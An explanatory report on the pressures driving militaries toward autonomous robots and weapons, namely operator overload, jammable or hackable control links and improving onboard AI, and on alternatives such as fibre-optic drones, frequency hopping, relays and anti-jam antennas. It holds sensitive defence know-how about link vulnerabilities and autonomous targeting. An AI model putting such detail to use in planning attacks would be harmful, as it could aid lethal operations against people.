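# Why militaries are expected to give robots more autonomy: better AI, overloaded operators and vulnerable control networks

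## How military robots are controlled

A military robot is a vehicle or weapon that has no one aboard and is directed by a distant person, its own software, or both. Most people call the flying ones drones. Armies also use wheeled and tracked robots on the ground, and navies have uncrewed boats and submarines. These machines scout, carry supplies, clear mines, bring back the wounded and attack. Nearly all of those now in service need a person to direct them for at least part of the job through a control link, which is a radio, satellite or cable connection. Onboard autonomy is a robot's ability to do a task with its own sensors and computer, without outside commands.

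Robots are now ordinary equipment in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, more than a thousand a day. Delta, Ukraine's battle-management software, records each mission, and specialists from Brave1, a defence technology cluster, check the results. The ministry counts completed missions, so its figures don't include the number of robots lost. UNITED24 Media describes the robots as remotely operated, so the growth is not evidence of autonomy, and a fourfold rise in missions presumably meant much more driving for human operators.

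*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, estimates that in the air, drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. The United States is reorganising its forces with this war in mind. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to establish by 1 October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary legislation, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (Vincent, 2026).

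### One strike, from launch to impact

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, often a quadcopter carrying an explosive charge, that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. According to CSIS, it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with one such drone. An engineer prepares the charge, the pilot flies the drone, a second operator monitors the sensor feeds and watches for electronic interference, and a commander decides whether to attack.

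After launch, the pilot navigates the drone to the area where the target is expected, avoiding trees, wires and places where the signal fades. The pilot and sensor operator then search the screen for a vehicle, a gun or a dugout. When they find something, someone must still identify it as hostile and select it as the target. The commander approves the strike, and the pilot flies the drone into the target. The pilot can turn away until the last second, for instance if a civilian comes into view, but only while the video is arriving, the commands are getting through and someone is paying attention.

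All these steps use the control link. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most such drones fall or drift off course.

Engineers can automate the steps one at a time. A drone can navigate on its own by satellite positioning or by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Recognition software can draw boxes around possible vehicles on the pilot's screen. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target and onboard software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the link drops. CSIS reports that navigation aids and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine. The crew still chooses the target when using any of these aids. In a further step, software takes over that choice by comparing the camera image with a description of permitted targets and attacking whatever matches.

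A military robot can be autonomous in some functions and not in others, so it makes little sense to call the whole machine autonomous without naming the function. A drone can navigate alone for an hour and still need a person's approval to strike. Conversely, sailors steer a warship by hand, but its close-in defence gun, once they have switched it on, picks out incoming missiles and fires at them by itself.

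| Function | Hand-flown FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Drone that selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software | Software |
| Search | Pilot and sensor operator | The same people, often with software marking candidates | Software |
| Choice of target | Crew | Crew | Software, within limits that people set before launch |
| Decision to strike | Commander, about this target | Commander, about this target | Commander, at launch, about any target within the limits |
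| Last stretch | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Recall | Pilot, while the link works | Pilot, while the link works | Possible only with a working link and an abort command |

Even in the last column, a person decides to launch the drone and sets its limits, but that person decides earlier and knows less about the target. A commander who approves an attack by a hand-flown drone can see the particular truck on the screen. In the last column, the commander approves an attack on whatever the software classifies as a truck, perhaps half an hour later and out of sight.

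Loose use of the word "autonomous" causes confusion. CSIS states that no one has fielded a drone with end-to-end autonomy, but a few pages later it says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Both statements could be true if they refer to different functions, but a reader cannot tell without knowing which functions each one covers.

### Terms for the human role

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot moment by moment over a communications link, which requires the operator's full attention and a fast connection. Wing Commander Guy Edwards of the Royal Air Force wrote in the 2010s that remotely operated aircraft commonly have a delay of one to five seconds (Edwards, in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*). That delay is tolerable on a long patrol but far too long when an aircraft has milliseconds to react to a supersonic missile.

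Under supervisory control, a person sets goals, the robot carries out the details and the person intervenes when needed. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a summary of a workshop supported by the US Army Research Laboratory, includes results from experimental ground vehicles that covered 600 kilometres in trials. The vehicles drove themselves for 93 percent of the distance at a site in Pennsylvania and 96 percent in an urban area. Each intervention took one to three minutes. Those are good figures for a person supervising one vehicle that is not under fire, but with ten vehicles, two may well need help at the same time.

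Three further phrases describe the person's part in a particular action, usually the use of force. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits until a person approves. A human *on* the loop can veto an action that will otherwise go ahead. A human *out of* the loop has no part in the action once the robot is launched. The first two can look alike in normal operation, but if the operator is distracted or the link fails, a system with a human on the loop will still fire, because it doesn't need approval.

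The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive for its own forces. It applies the term to a weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that "human" had been dropped from the earlier wording, "human operator", but the change has little effect because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

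A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects its own targets. This includes a weapon with a human on the loop, because it can select and attack a target without any input, even though somebody is able to stop it. A drone with terminal guidance is not autonomous if an operator chose what it homes in on. The Department of Defense calls that kind of weapon semi-autonomous. The operator may choose a single target, such as a tank, or a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A drone programmed to find and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is too general to count as the operator's choice of target. The two kinds of drone could be the same aircraft with the same camera, running different software.

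The Department of Defense directive does not cover many of the machines people think of as military robots. It excludes unarmed platforms, however independent they are, and munitions that an operator guides by hand. Ukraine's supply robots would therefore fall outside it, as would, on a plain reading, an FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact. The directive also does not use the phrase "human in the loop". It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, found that even a four-star general had misunderstood the policy on this point.

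On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 version of the directive. CSIS wants the new definition to cover not only the drone but also the software that combines reports, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, because it says the decision to strike is increasingly made there. The proposal makes sense, because if a program on a server picks the targets and a simple drone flies to the coordinates, a definition limited to the drone would miss the program that chooses what to strike.

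### What the control link carries

The operator sends the robot commands such as turn left, climb, go to this point, release or come back. The robot sends back video and telemetry, which consists of short readings such as position, speed and battery charge. The robot sends far more data than it receives.

A pilot's stick movements amount to four numbers, for throttle, roll, pitch and yaw. At 11 bits each and 50 updates a second, they need

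4 × 11 × 50 = 2,200 bits per second.

A modest colour picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, needs

1,280 × 720 × 24 × 30 ≈ 660 million bits per second

before compression. Compression exploits the fact that neighbouring pixels and successive frames resemble one another, and it can bring the stream down to perhaps 5 million bits per second. That is still more than 2,000 times the commands. Real links add error correction and other overhead, which changes the ratio without closing the gap. A command has to convey only what the pilot wants, whereas a picture has to convey everything the pilot might need to notice.

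Capacity matters because drones share limited radio spectrum. A hundred drones each sending video at 5 million bits per second need 500 million bits per second in total. The problem is worse for ground robots, which need more detailed imagery than aircraft because obstacles are close and the scene changes quickly. Twenty years ago, bandwidth already limited how much detail they could send, according to the National Research Council.

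Autonomy reduces the amount of data a drone has to exchange with its operator. A drone that can navigate by itself needs only a destination, sent once as latitude, longitude and height, which fit into three 32-bit numbers, or 96 bits in all. It can then fly most of the route without transmitting. But if a person is to approve the strike, that person has to see the target, so the drone has to send back a picture at the end of the flight. The link is often hardest to maintain at that point, because the drone is far from its operator, low behind hills or buildings and close to the enemy's jammers.

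Links also connect robots to command posts and to one another. Under centralised control, robots report to one planner or server, which assigns each one a task. Under decentralised control, a commander sets the goals and the robots divide the work among themselves. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another and take orders as a group. It can be controlled in either way or by a mixture of the two.

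### The pressure for more autonomy

Militaries wanted to reduce the load on operators and control links long before the present wave of AI. At the 2004 workshop, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory listed the reasons for high levels of autonomy in military systems, including more robots per person, a lower data rate and less supervisory workload. Since then, the software and the number of robots have changed, and the enemy now attacks the link every day.

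Armed forces are now under pressure to give robots more autonomy for three reasons. AI on board the robots can do more, including recognition and navigation tasks that used to need a person. One person can effectively control only a limited number of robots at the same time, known as the fan-out, and so cannot closely supervise a large fleet. An enemy can also jam or hack the links and networks that carry human commands.

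People who accept all three reasons for expecting more autonomy still disagree about what should follow. Some argue that autonomy is a military necessity, because a force that waits for a person at every step will lose to one that does not. Others think people can stay in control if engineers give them better links and interfaces. A third group argues that law should limit autonomy in weapons, whatever its military advantages. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the 2023 directive with Human Rights Watch, reported that calls for a binding international agreement were growing, but that the United States, Russia, China and other countries investing heavily in military AI had consistently resisted negotiating one.

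## The case that more autonomy is a military necessity

People were calling autonomy a military necessity a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, complained that the armed forces made too little use of the autonomy they already had. Uncrewed aircraft could already take off and land by themselves, follow waypoints, plan a route and fly home after losing contact. The Board wanted software that would need fewer people and ease the "high cognitive load" on operators. It also noted that most American experience came from wars in which nobody contested US control of the air, and told programme managers to consider jamming and cyber-attacks.

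The Board wrote that the value of uncrewed systems is to extend what people can do, "not to provide a direct human replacement." It also rejected the "levels of autonomy" that many Pentagon-funded studies had developed, because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its supervisor share the work.

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) is more urgent. The Board concluded that advances in AI had brought autonomy to a "tipping point" in value, and that the Pentagon "must take immediate action to accelerate its exploitation of autonomy". It thought autonomy would help most where decisions have to be fast, data are plentiful or varied, communications are intermittent, many actions must be coordinated, or the mission is dangerous or very long. The matter was urgent partly because commercial firms were advancing the technology and adversaries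 could buy it too.

Military engineers said much the same that year at a communications conference in Baltimore, which C4ISRNet covered. Signe Redfield, a roboticist at the Naval Research Laboratory, said the military was moving towards autonomy because it had to, since "a massive chunk of problems" was "completely intractable" without it. Charles Shoemaker, who had listed the Army's reasons at the 2004 workshop, gave nearly the same list again, adding robots that relay communications by themselves. The Army's reasons had hardly changed in twelve years, so the demand for autonomy can't be a product of the latest AI, though better AI has made it easier to meet.

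Pete Hegseth, the current Defense Secretary, puts more weight on rivals. In a June memorandum from the Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself), *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), he wrote that adversaries together make millions of uncrewed systems a year while the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". Hegseth created a single manager for nearly all US uncrewed systems and told the Pentagon's policy office to coordinate all policy on them with that manager, which gives the official whose job is to field drones quickly a say in the rules for using them.

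### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Fleets of robots are growing faster than armed forces can supply operators.
2. One person can pay close attention to only a few robots at a time.
3. A capable enemy will attack the links between robots and people.
4. AI on board the robots is good enough to take over work that people now do.
5. Rivals will adopt autonomy whatever one's own side decides.

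Fleets are growing, but their size is a poor guide to how many operators they need. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a single competition, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, and that American commanders can't spare troops to operate drones one at a time as the Ukrainians do. But a crew that flies ten attack drones one after another needs only one pilot. Operators run short when many robots have to act at once, as in a massed attack, or when robots survive and work for hours, as supply vehicles do.

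The case for autonomy is also budgetary. The opinion piece *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US think tank, called robotic autonomy "almost fiscally inevitable" because personnel costs were consuming the defence budget and many robots cost a tenth as much as a soldier in the field. But a robot that needs its own full-time pilot saves no salary, so the argument holds only if the software is good enough for one person to run several robots.

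Most people on every side of the debate agree that operators' attention is limited and that enemies will attack control links, but they disagree about how much autonomy these problems require. CSBA predicted that in a war with a stronger opponent, remote-controlled weapons would be "impossible to protect unless they are made autonomous". That goes too far, because engineers can also make a link harder to jam or hack, and a robot that flies without a link can still be shot down.

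The fourth premise is weakest when people state it without naming a task. Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, as saying that if a small delivery robot made by the company Coco can carry goods from place to place, "surely your Army can figure this out". The comparison is fair for hauling supplies along a usable road, but it offers little evidence that a robot could cross shell craters under attack, and none that it could tell a soldier from a farmer.

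Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, took the opposite position on weapons in early 2026. It accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that frontier AI systems (the most capable models available) were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. AI has improved a good deal since then, but the largest models run in data centres, so a small drone that has lost its link can't use them and has to rely on whatever fits on its own computer.

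Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wants to give swarms of drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy to compete with rivals such as China, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The article describes China as a rival that *could* do the same, which is a claim about the future. CSIS's remark about Russia's "fully autonomous systems" is too vague to add much. American officials who warn about rivals are also asking for money. Hegseth wants $50 billion from Congress to expand autonomous and robotic systems, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). These officials may still be right about China, but if Chinese planners reason the same way about the United States, each side's preparations will confirm the other's fears.

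Advocates often present the argument as a single package, although its conclusions need different premises.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One person should direct several robots that drive or fly themselves | 1 and 2, plus 4 for navigation | A way for robots to call for help |
| A robot should carry on or come home after losing its link | 3, plus 4 for navigation | A rule, set before launch, about what it may do |
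| A weapon should choose and attack targets without approval | 3, or 1 and 2 if there are too many targets to approve, plus 4 for recognising lawful targets | A reason to think that holding fire would do more harm than mistaken strikes |
| A state should do any of these things soon | 5, plus the premises for the thing itself | Evidence that the rival's version works |

The missing step in the third row matters most. Designers could make a strike drone turn back or destroy itself harmlessly if it loses contact before anyone has approved a target. Anyone who wants it to attack instead must argue that losing the strike would be worse than risking hitting the wrong thing. Many commanders would accept that risk when the target is a column of tanks in open country. They may well reject it in a town full of civilians, even though the same premises about jamming and operators hold there.

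Speed is a separate argument for autonomy, and it applies even when fleets are small and control links work. Michael gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. He said a person might not be able to pick out the target by eye, and an automatic response would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space. He made a similar case for a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. These are good examples, but they concern defence against incoming objects. At the Baltimore conference, David Scheidt of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, who thought decision speed a good argument for autonomy, conceded that it weakens when there is more time to decide. The crew of a drone that flies for half an hour towards a truck usually have some time to decide, provided they can still communicate with it.

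### How the pressures combine

Each pressure has a remedy short of letting weapons choose their own targets, but a remedy for one often makes another worse.

An army with 100 drones and five operators could use a central server to assign tasks, while the operators watch the whole fleet on a few screens and step in when something looks wrong. This reduces the operators' workload but gives an attacker a single target. Jamming the server's links can leave the fleet without instructions, and someone who breaks into the server might stop every drone or send it to the wrong place. If each drone had its own pilot, an intruder would have to break into many separate control stations to do as much damage, unless the stations all ran the same faulty software. Central control also needs enough network capacity to carry video from all 100 drones to the same place.

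Jamming, in turn, adds to the operators' work. Imagine that one person supervises 20 robots, each of which needs help 5 percent of the time, and that the person can deal with two at once. On average only one robot needs help. If the robots run into trouble independently, the chance that more than two need help at the same moment is

1 − (0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ + 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸) ≈ 0.08,

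so the operator falls behind about 8 percent of the time. Now an enemy switches on a jammer that covers the whole area. The robots' troubles are no longer independent. All 20 may need help together, and the operator has the worst connection of the day with which to give it. A staffing plan that works in a quiet exercise can fail in battle for this reason alone.

Militaries can also use the attention that more capable software saves to run more robots. If the software halves the attention each robot needs, a commander can double the fleet, or keep the same robots and let the operators watch them more closely. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, says in *Autonomous Warfare* that it wants to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass". A force with that aim will usually choose more robots. Its operators will be as busy as before, each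 robot will get half as much of their attention, and the radio spectrum will be more crowded.

Advocates favor onboard autonomy because it eases both the staffing and communications problems. A robot that can navigate and cope with surprises needs less attention from its operator and sends less data over the link. The table compares onboard autonomy with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Operator load | Exposure to jamming | Exposure to hacking | Human control |
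|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per robot | Very high: at least one person's full attention | High for the whole mission | Spread over many links and control stations, though shared software can connect them | Close: the pilot can turn away until the last second while the link works |
| Central server that runs the fleet for a few people | Low per robot | High: robots that wait for the server stop when they lose it | Concentrated: one break-in can affect the whole fleet | Wide but thin: people can redirect or halt everything, but see little of each robot |
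| Onboard autonomy with a supervisor on the link | Low in quiet periods, with sudden peaks | Moderate: the robot keeps moving but can't receive approval or a veto | Fewer commands to forge, but the link and the onboard software are still ways in | Depends on the rule for a lost link |
| No link after launch | None after launch | None for commands, though satellite navigation may still fail | No command link to attack in flight, but tampering before launch is possible | Ends at launch: no recall |

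Most American officials describe something like the third arrangement, in which the robots manage the details and a person supervises. How much control that person has depends largely on what the robot does when it loses contact. If it holds fire or goes home, jamming can stop an attack but can't remove the person from the decision. If it goes on to choose and attack a target, then in a jammed area it strikes without human approval, like a weapon with no link at all. Two armies could buy identical drones and describe both as supervised, but set them to respond differently to a lost link.

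### What the United States is buying

The largest of the new control projects first addresses the shortage of operators' attention. On 13 January 2026, DIU launched a $100 million prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" (DIU, 2026). The software would turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into detailed commands for a mixed fleet of air, land and sea robots. It is meant to let one service member direct a whole group without special training.

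Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives examples of the orders such software must interpret. One puts five craft into a formation. Another tells robots to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry out the second, the software has to determine what counts as a threat, so even a plain order can leave it an important decision.

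DIU's guidance to companies also says that the orchestrator has to work when connections come and go, and may "eventually" need to run without access to the cloud. It must show operators which robots they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". This last requirement is sensible because an operator who sees twenty robots in formation on a screen may assume that all twenty will respond to commands, even when six have received no signal for five minutes.

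According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the challenge was to last six months and have five phases, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases were to cover target acquisition and finally engagement. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps lead preparations for the new Autonomous Warfare Command, as saying that such capabilities "cut operator workload". The Pentagon will publish the results only when the challenge ends, so there are no public figures yet on how many robots one person managed, or how well.

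A second project, Swarm Forge, does more to address the threat to central control. In its first experiment, at Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January, one "brain" drone led three expendable ones, which hit three mock tanks within seconds. A group with one leader has an obvious weak point. When the Pentagon invited companies to further trials in March, it asked for decentralised control so that the loss of one machine would not stop the rest, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* reported. It also wanted drones from different makers to work together, and to navigate and communicate despite jamming. The Pentagon scheduled the trials for 22 to 26 June and required at least four drones in the air at once. Officials admitted in the invitation that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" for large robotic attacks.

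The third project puts swarm software on a weapon that US forces have already used in combat, against Iran. LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is a one-way attack drone about ten feet long that American engineers copied from the Iranian Shahed 136. It costs roughly $35,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone*. In May 2026 Shield AI, a US defence company, announced that the Pentagon had chosen its Hivemind software for a pilot programme. An ordinary autopilot follows a preplanned route, but Shield AI says Hivemind can change the route, avoid obstacles and coordinate several drones as conditions change. The company promised a demonstration in the autumn.

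Of the three projects, LUCAS fits the necessity argument best. Long-range attack drones may arrive together, far from their operators and in airspace where the enemy is jamming signals, so it would be hard to provide a separate pilot for each drone and even harder to keep the pilots connected. The argument is weaker for a short-range drone whose crew is a few kilometres away and can launch another if the first fails.

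The administration has asked for $53.6 billion in the 2027 financial year for autonomy, drones and supply in contested areas, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone*. Hegseth's $50 billion may overlap with that sum. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team preparing the command had given officials early deadlines.

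Hegseth draws a broader lesson from Ukraine than the need for autonomy. In the September speech announcing the command, which Vincent covered, he spoke of "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" and promised to bring front-line troops, engineers and companies closer together. A force could do all of that with hand-flown drones. He also promised new military specialisms and careers for people who work with autonomous systems, which suggests he expects the military to still need skilled people.

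### Who decides to strike

Officials and suppliers give differing accounts of how much these systems decide. In the Pentagon's video of the January test of a four-drone swarm, a narrator says "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit" before the others attack. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, the swarm was semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but if the narrator is right, it could have been an autonomous weapon system.

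Shield AI's statements about Hivemind are just as unclear. The company says the software will let LUCAS drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", but also that a single operator will control any decision to strike. Both statements can be true if the drones decide only on routes and positions. But that doesn't explain what the drones would do if they couldn't reach the operator, which is the situation the software is supposed to handle.

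The Swarm Forge invitation is worded even more loosely. Officials asked for "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command", and for drones that can autonomously complete a mission, from finding a target to "finishing" it. Command could mean approving each target or merely ordering the mission. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, was clearer at the Orchestrator's launch in January, when he called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. That standard is hard to meet when one person directs many machines over a link that keeps failing.

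Some of the companies have set their own limits. OpenAI, which joined the Orchestrator challenge through a partner, restricted its part to functions such as voice control and excluded target selection, The Decoder reported, citing Bloomberg. Several defence officials also wanted to confine generative AI to translating commands. Anthropic submitted a proposal too, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), while refusing to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Presumably these companies see a firm distinction between passing on an order and deciding whom to attack, but the order about Line Bravo suggests that this distinction will be hard to maintain.

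The Pentagon does not want suppliers to set the limits on autonomy. Michael said on a podcast, as reported by SecurityWeek, that the military is working out different levels of autonomy for different risks. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for missile defence and for a drone swarm, but he couldn't predict every use over the next 20 years and wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. The Pentagon ended the talks by designating the company a supply chain risk, which cut it off from defence work, while Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms.

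## The case for keeping people in control through better links and interfaces

The argument that militaries need more autonomous robots depends heavily on unreliable control links and overloaded operators. Some engineers and researchers try to fix these problems directly. They give a drone that keeps losing its signal a better link, and when one person can't follow 20 robots, they improve the display or add a second operator. Each remedy has drawbacks, but on this view an army should try them before it lets weapons choose their own targets.

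### Fibre-optic cable

The most direct way to prevent jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre, thinner than fishing line, which unwinds as the drone flies. Commands and video travel along the fibre as pulses of light. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), makers replace the radio modules and antennas with the spool and a converter that connects the fibre to the electronics. The enemy has no radio control signal to jam, and the video takes up none of the crowded radio spectrum. Light covers 20 kilometres of glass in about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the pilot can steer, or turn away, right up to impact.

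Russia began using fiber-optic drones in the spring of 2024, according to Altman (2025) in *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War*. They first appeared in large numbers that August, after Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio he calls unprecedented and attributes partly to the drones. Ukraine's reliance on a single road to supply its troops there probably also explains much of the ratio.

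Ukraine was slow to catch up. In May 2025 a drone commander in the Azov brigade told Altman that fewer than 5 percent of his unit's drones used fibre, because good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months. By January 2026 the state had delivered 352,000 fibre-optic drones in about half a year, yet an officer told Ukrainska Pravda that they made up at most 15 percent of all drones along the front. In September, Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026) that fibre's share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70 percent. The January and September figures cover different forces, so they don't show how fast fibre use grew across the whole army. Russia is also still expanding its use. On 19 November a Ukrainian presidential adviser said that Russian forces had stepped up flights of fibre-controlled Molniya drones in several areas, according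 to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

The range of fibre-optic drones has grown too. Most Ukrainian units were working at 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and Sutea describes one model that reaches about 40. Euromaidan Press' *Unjammable Russian fiber-optic drone reaches Kharkiv for first time* (2026) reports that on 25 February a Russian fibre-optic drone reached the city of Kharkiv for the first time, where it hit a tree. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that by November a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia. But experts cited by the Odessa Journal said that beyond 40 kilometres the weight of the reel forces designers to shrink the warhead, and that a larger frame to carry it makes the drone clumsy.

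Even a shorter fibre-optic cable has drawbacks. The canister can weigh up to 5 kilograms, engineers told Roche (2026) in *‘A Revolution in Drone Warfare’*, and it makes the drone easier to see and shoot. Branches snag the fibre, a passing car or animal can break it, and it can help the enemy find the crew. A fibre-optic drone with a range of 10 kilometres cost about $1,200 in May 2025, but demand from the war and from data centres has since pushed up the price of fibre, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber Optic* (2026). China has more than 60 percent of the world's capacity to make the fibre, according to *俄烏戰爭光纖無人機發展受矚 俄中合作增威脅【獨家】* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency.

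The Azov commander said that a working fibre-optic drone had about a 50 percent chance of hitting its target, and that a radio drone's chance of even reaching its target could fall to 30 percent. In C4ISRNET's *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (2025), an analyst who helps train pilots for a National Guard drone unit thought 40 to 50 percent was the best anyone could achieve with fibre, because artillery, wind, power lines and other Ukrainian drones all cut cables. The best radio pilots succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time, average ones 40 to 50 percent, and beginners as little as 20 percent. One manufacturer's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the drones' success, told Roche that Ukrainian drones hit 80 percent of the time.

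These estimates come from people in different units facing different jammers. They suggest that fibre replaces the risk of jamming with the risk of a broken cable, which is worthwhile where jamming is heavy but not for an expert pilot who can find a clear frequency. Fibre doesn't reduce operator overload, since each hand-flown drone still needs a pilot. The analyst said pilots were already scarce and took at least three months to train from scratch.

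### Radio that is harder to jam

Where a cable is impractical, engineers can make the radio link more robust. With frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver change channels many times a second in a shared secret order. An enemy trying to jam the signal by drowning it in noise must then spread the jammer's power across the whole band or guess the next channel.

The width of the band divided by the data rate gives a rough measure of the protection, known as processing gain. Take a band 20 million hertz wide. For a pilot's commands, at 2,200 bits per second, the ratio is

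20,000,000 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 9,000.

For video at 5 million bits per second it is only 4. Hopping and similar techniques therefore protect commands far better than video. An operator who loses the camera view may still be able to order a drone home, but can't judge what it is about to hit.

Ukrainian crews also use cruder methods. Some fit two or three receivers on separate frequencies, with antennas that pick up differently oriented radio waves, so the drone can still receive its pilot's signal if one channel fails. The analyst C4ISRNET interviewed collects reports on which frequencies the Russians are jamming and tells pilots where the gaps are. He said Russian equipment can cover almost the whole spectrum, but the Russians lack the crews and power to run it day and night. The Azov commander told Altman that once Russian engineers learn to jam a channel, they distribute the solution quickly and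 his side has to change again. The drones the state supplied usually couldn't work more than five to eight kilometres beyond the front line.

In *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, O'Hanlon (2022) also expected better computers to improve frequency hopping and let radios switch between networks, but he expected jamming and cyberattacks to become much more threatening.

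Directional antennas concentrate the signal in a narrow beam and pick up little from the sides. They have to follow the moving drone, and they help less when the jammer lies in the same direction as the drone.

A relay drone shortens the distance instead. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a relay one-tenth as far away delivers a signal 100 times as strong for the same power. It can also carry the signal over a hill or into a street. Azov crews have landed a repeater on a roof and flown a second drone inside the building, with what their commander called a perfect picture. Fixed-wing drones have carried small attack drones 30 to 50 kilometres, released them and relayed their signals. The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, reports that Russian forces have used such motherships since at least August 2025. It also says Russian developers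 have reportedly made fibre-guided drones that act as repeaters for others, extending their range to as much as 60 kilometres.

But a relay is one more aircraft to manage, and if the enemy shoots it down, every drone that depends on it loses contact. By September 2026, drone carriers had "faded away" in Ukraine, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*.

Satellites can relay the control link past hills and over the horizon, and the robot's antenna can point upwards, away from jammers on the ground. The delay depends on the satellite's altitude. A command and the picture that comes back cover the distance between the ground and the satellite four times. With a geostationary satellite 36,000 kilometres up, this takes about half a second before any processing. With a satellite 550 kilometres up, it takes less than a hundredth of a second, which is short enough for steering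 by hand. However, the terminal is usually too heavy and expensive for a cheap attack drone, and the army comes to depend on whoever runs the satellites.

### Navigation that resists jamming

A weapon that flies to coordinates needs to know its own position, but signals from navigation satellites are very faint when they arrive. Jam-resistant antennas have several small elements side by side. A signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and a processor combines the results so that signals from a jammer's direction cancel out while those from the satellites remain. An array of *n* elements can cancel signals from at most *n* − 1 directions at once. Texty.org.ua (2026), in *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate*, therefore says that an enemy needs interference from at least 32 directions to jam a 32-element receiver.

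Russia fits these antennas to its guided bombs, which are ordinary bombs with wings and satellite navigation. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the antennas went from four elements to eight by March 2024, to 12 by April 2025 and later to 16. Some bombs now carry two 16-element antennas.

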